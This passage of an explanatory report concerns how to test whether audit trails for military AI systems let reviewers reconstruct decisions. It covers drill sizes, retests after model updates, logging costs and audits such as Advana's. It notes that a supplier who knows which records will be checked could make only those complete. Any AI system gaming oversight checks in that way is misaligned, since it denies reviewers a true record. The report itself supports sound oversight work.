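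Even if ten drills all succeed, the trail could still fail for up to about 26 percent of decisions. Drills are a good way to find faults in a record, but the larger sample is needed to estimate how often those faults occur. The trail for an AI office assistant could pass with fewer drills and a smaller sample.

The supplier should not choose the test cases, because a supplier who knows which decisions the reviewers will examine can make sure those records are complete. According to Courtney, Pentagon test policy requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, and the same reasoning applies to drills.

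### When to test again

A trail that passed in March may fail in April because somebody changed the system.

| Event | What may break | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The version field, the format of replies, access to the model's reasoning | Run 50 saved requests and check every field automatically |
| New data source | Identifiers, clocks, alerts for a silent feed | Cut the feed, set its clock wrong, and match one day's reports against the source's own count |
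| New mission | The list of questions | Write a new list with a lawyer and run a full drill |

For example, if the unit began using its route planner to evacuate casualties, a reviewer would want to know how urgently each patient needed treatment, but the fuel convoy's record has no field for that.

Frequent model updates make automatic checks necessary. The defense secretary's January 2026 memorandum calls for the latest models to be available within 30 days of public release, but Courtney reports that security authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer. The memorandum also created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could waive a logging test that exists only in department policy, so a short test that staff can finish in an afternoon is less likely to be waived.

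### Storage, delay and staff time

Storage costs little for text and still images, but video needs far more space. A thousand decisions a day, each with a 20-kilobyte record and a 500-kilobyte screen image, would take up about 190 gigabytes a year.

Engineers should run the same tasks with logging on and off to measure the delay it adds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that large log entries can also change an agent's behaviour by using up memory or its text allowance.

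Staff time is probably the largest cost of testing. One drill takes four reviewers four hours each and might take the organiser another twelve, or 28 hours in total. Checking 300 records at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Four drills and two samples a year would take 212 hours, a little over five working weeks for one person. A headquarters could spare that time, but a small unit would need outside help. Officials responsible for Advana told the inspector general that staff shortages and high turnover had contributed to the weaknesses in its controls.

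The evidence that better records improve later reviews is still anecdotal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one organisation whose reviews had consisted of competing opinions until its system began recording decisions, inputs and outcomes.

### Published military tests

Few published military tests examine logging, and none appears to have scored how well reviewers who were not present could answer questions from the records alone. The closest is the Advana audit, which tested 20 security controls and found that the responsible office had no effective process for monitoring users' access. The office also did not check whether data arrived complete and accurate, nor did it notify the owners of source systems when a transfer failed. A dead feed like the one behind the failed convoy could therefore go unnoticed. Officials had thought the NIST requirements did not apply to every source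 system. When the report came out in May 2026, the department had not agreed to or fully addressed 10 of its 12 recommendations.

Other reviews cover different subjects or are classified. GAO's October 2026 review focused on guidance, responsibilities and staffing. The DoD inspector general also completed a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, but lists the February 2026 report as classified, so the public cannot tell whether the evaluation tested any logs.

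An independent examiner gave the Department of War's War Data Platform a clean opinion for November 2025 to June 2026, covering both the design of its controls and how well they worked. The opinion concerns financial reporting, but the department could arrange a similar test of decision records.

An internal Army review found a serious logging failure in Next Generation Command and Control, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, before the system was fielded. The Army's chief technology officer assessed a prototype in a September 2025 memo. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), the memo warned that any authorised user could reach sensitive classified information, with no log of what they did. Anduril, the lead contractor, called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already addressed the concerns.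 Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, and the Army's chief information officer said the review had helped to reduce the risks.

The U.S. Army announced in *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) that by June 2026 the system had been through operational trials with two infantry divisions and was moving from prototype to delivery. The Army does not appear to have published a test of whether a reviewer can now reconstruct what a user did.
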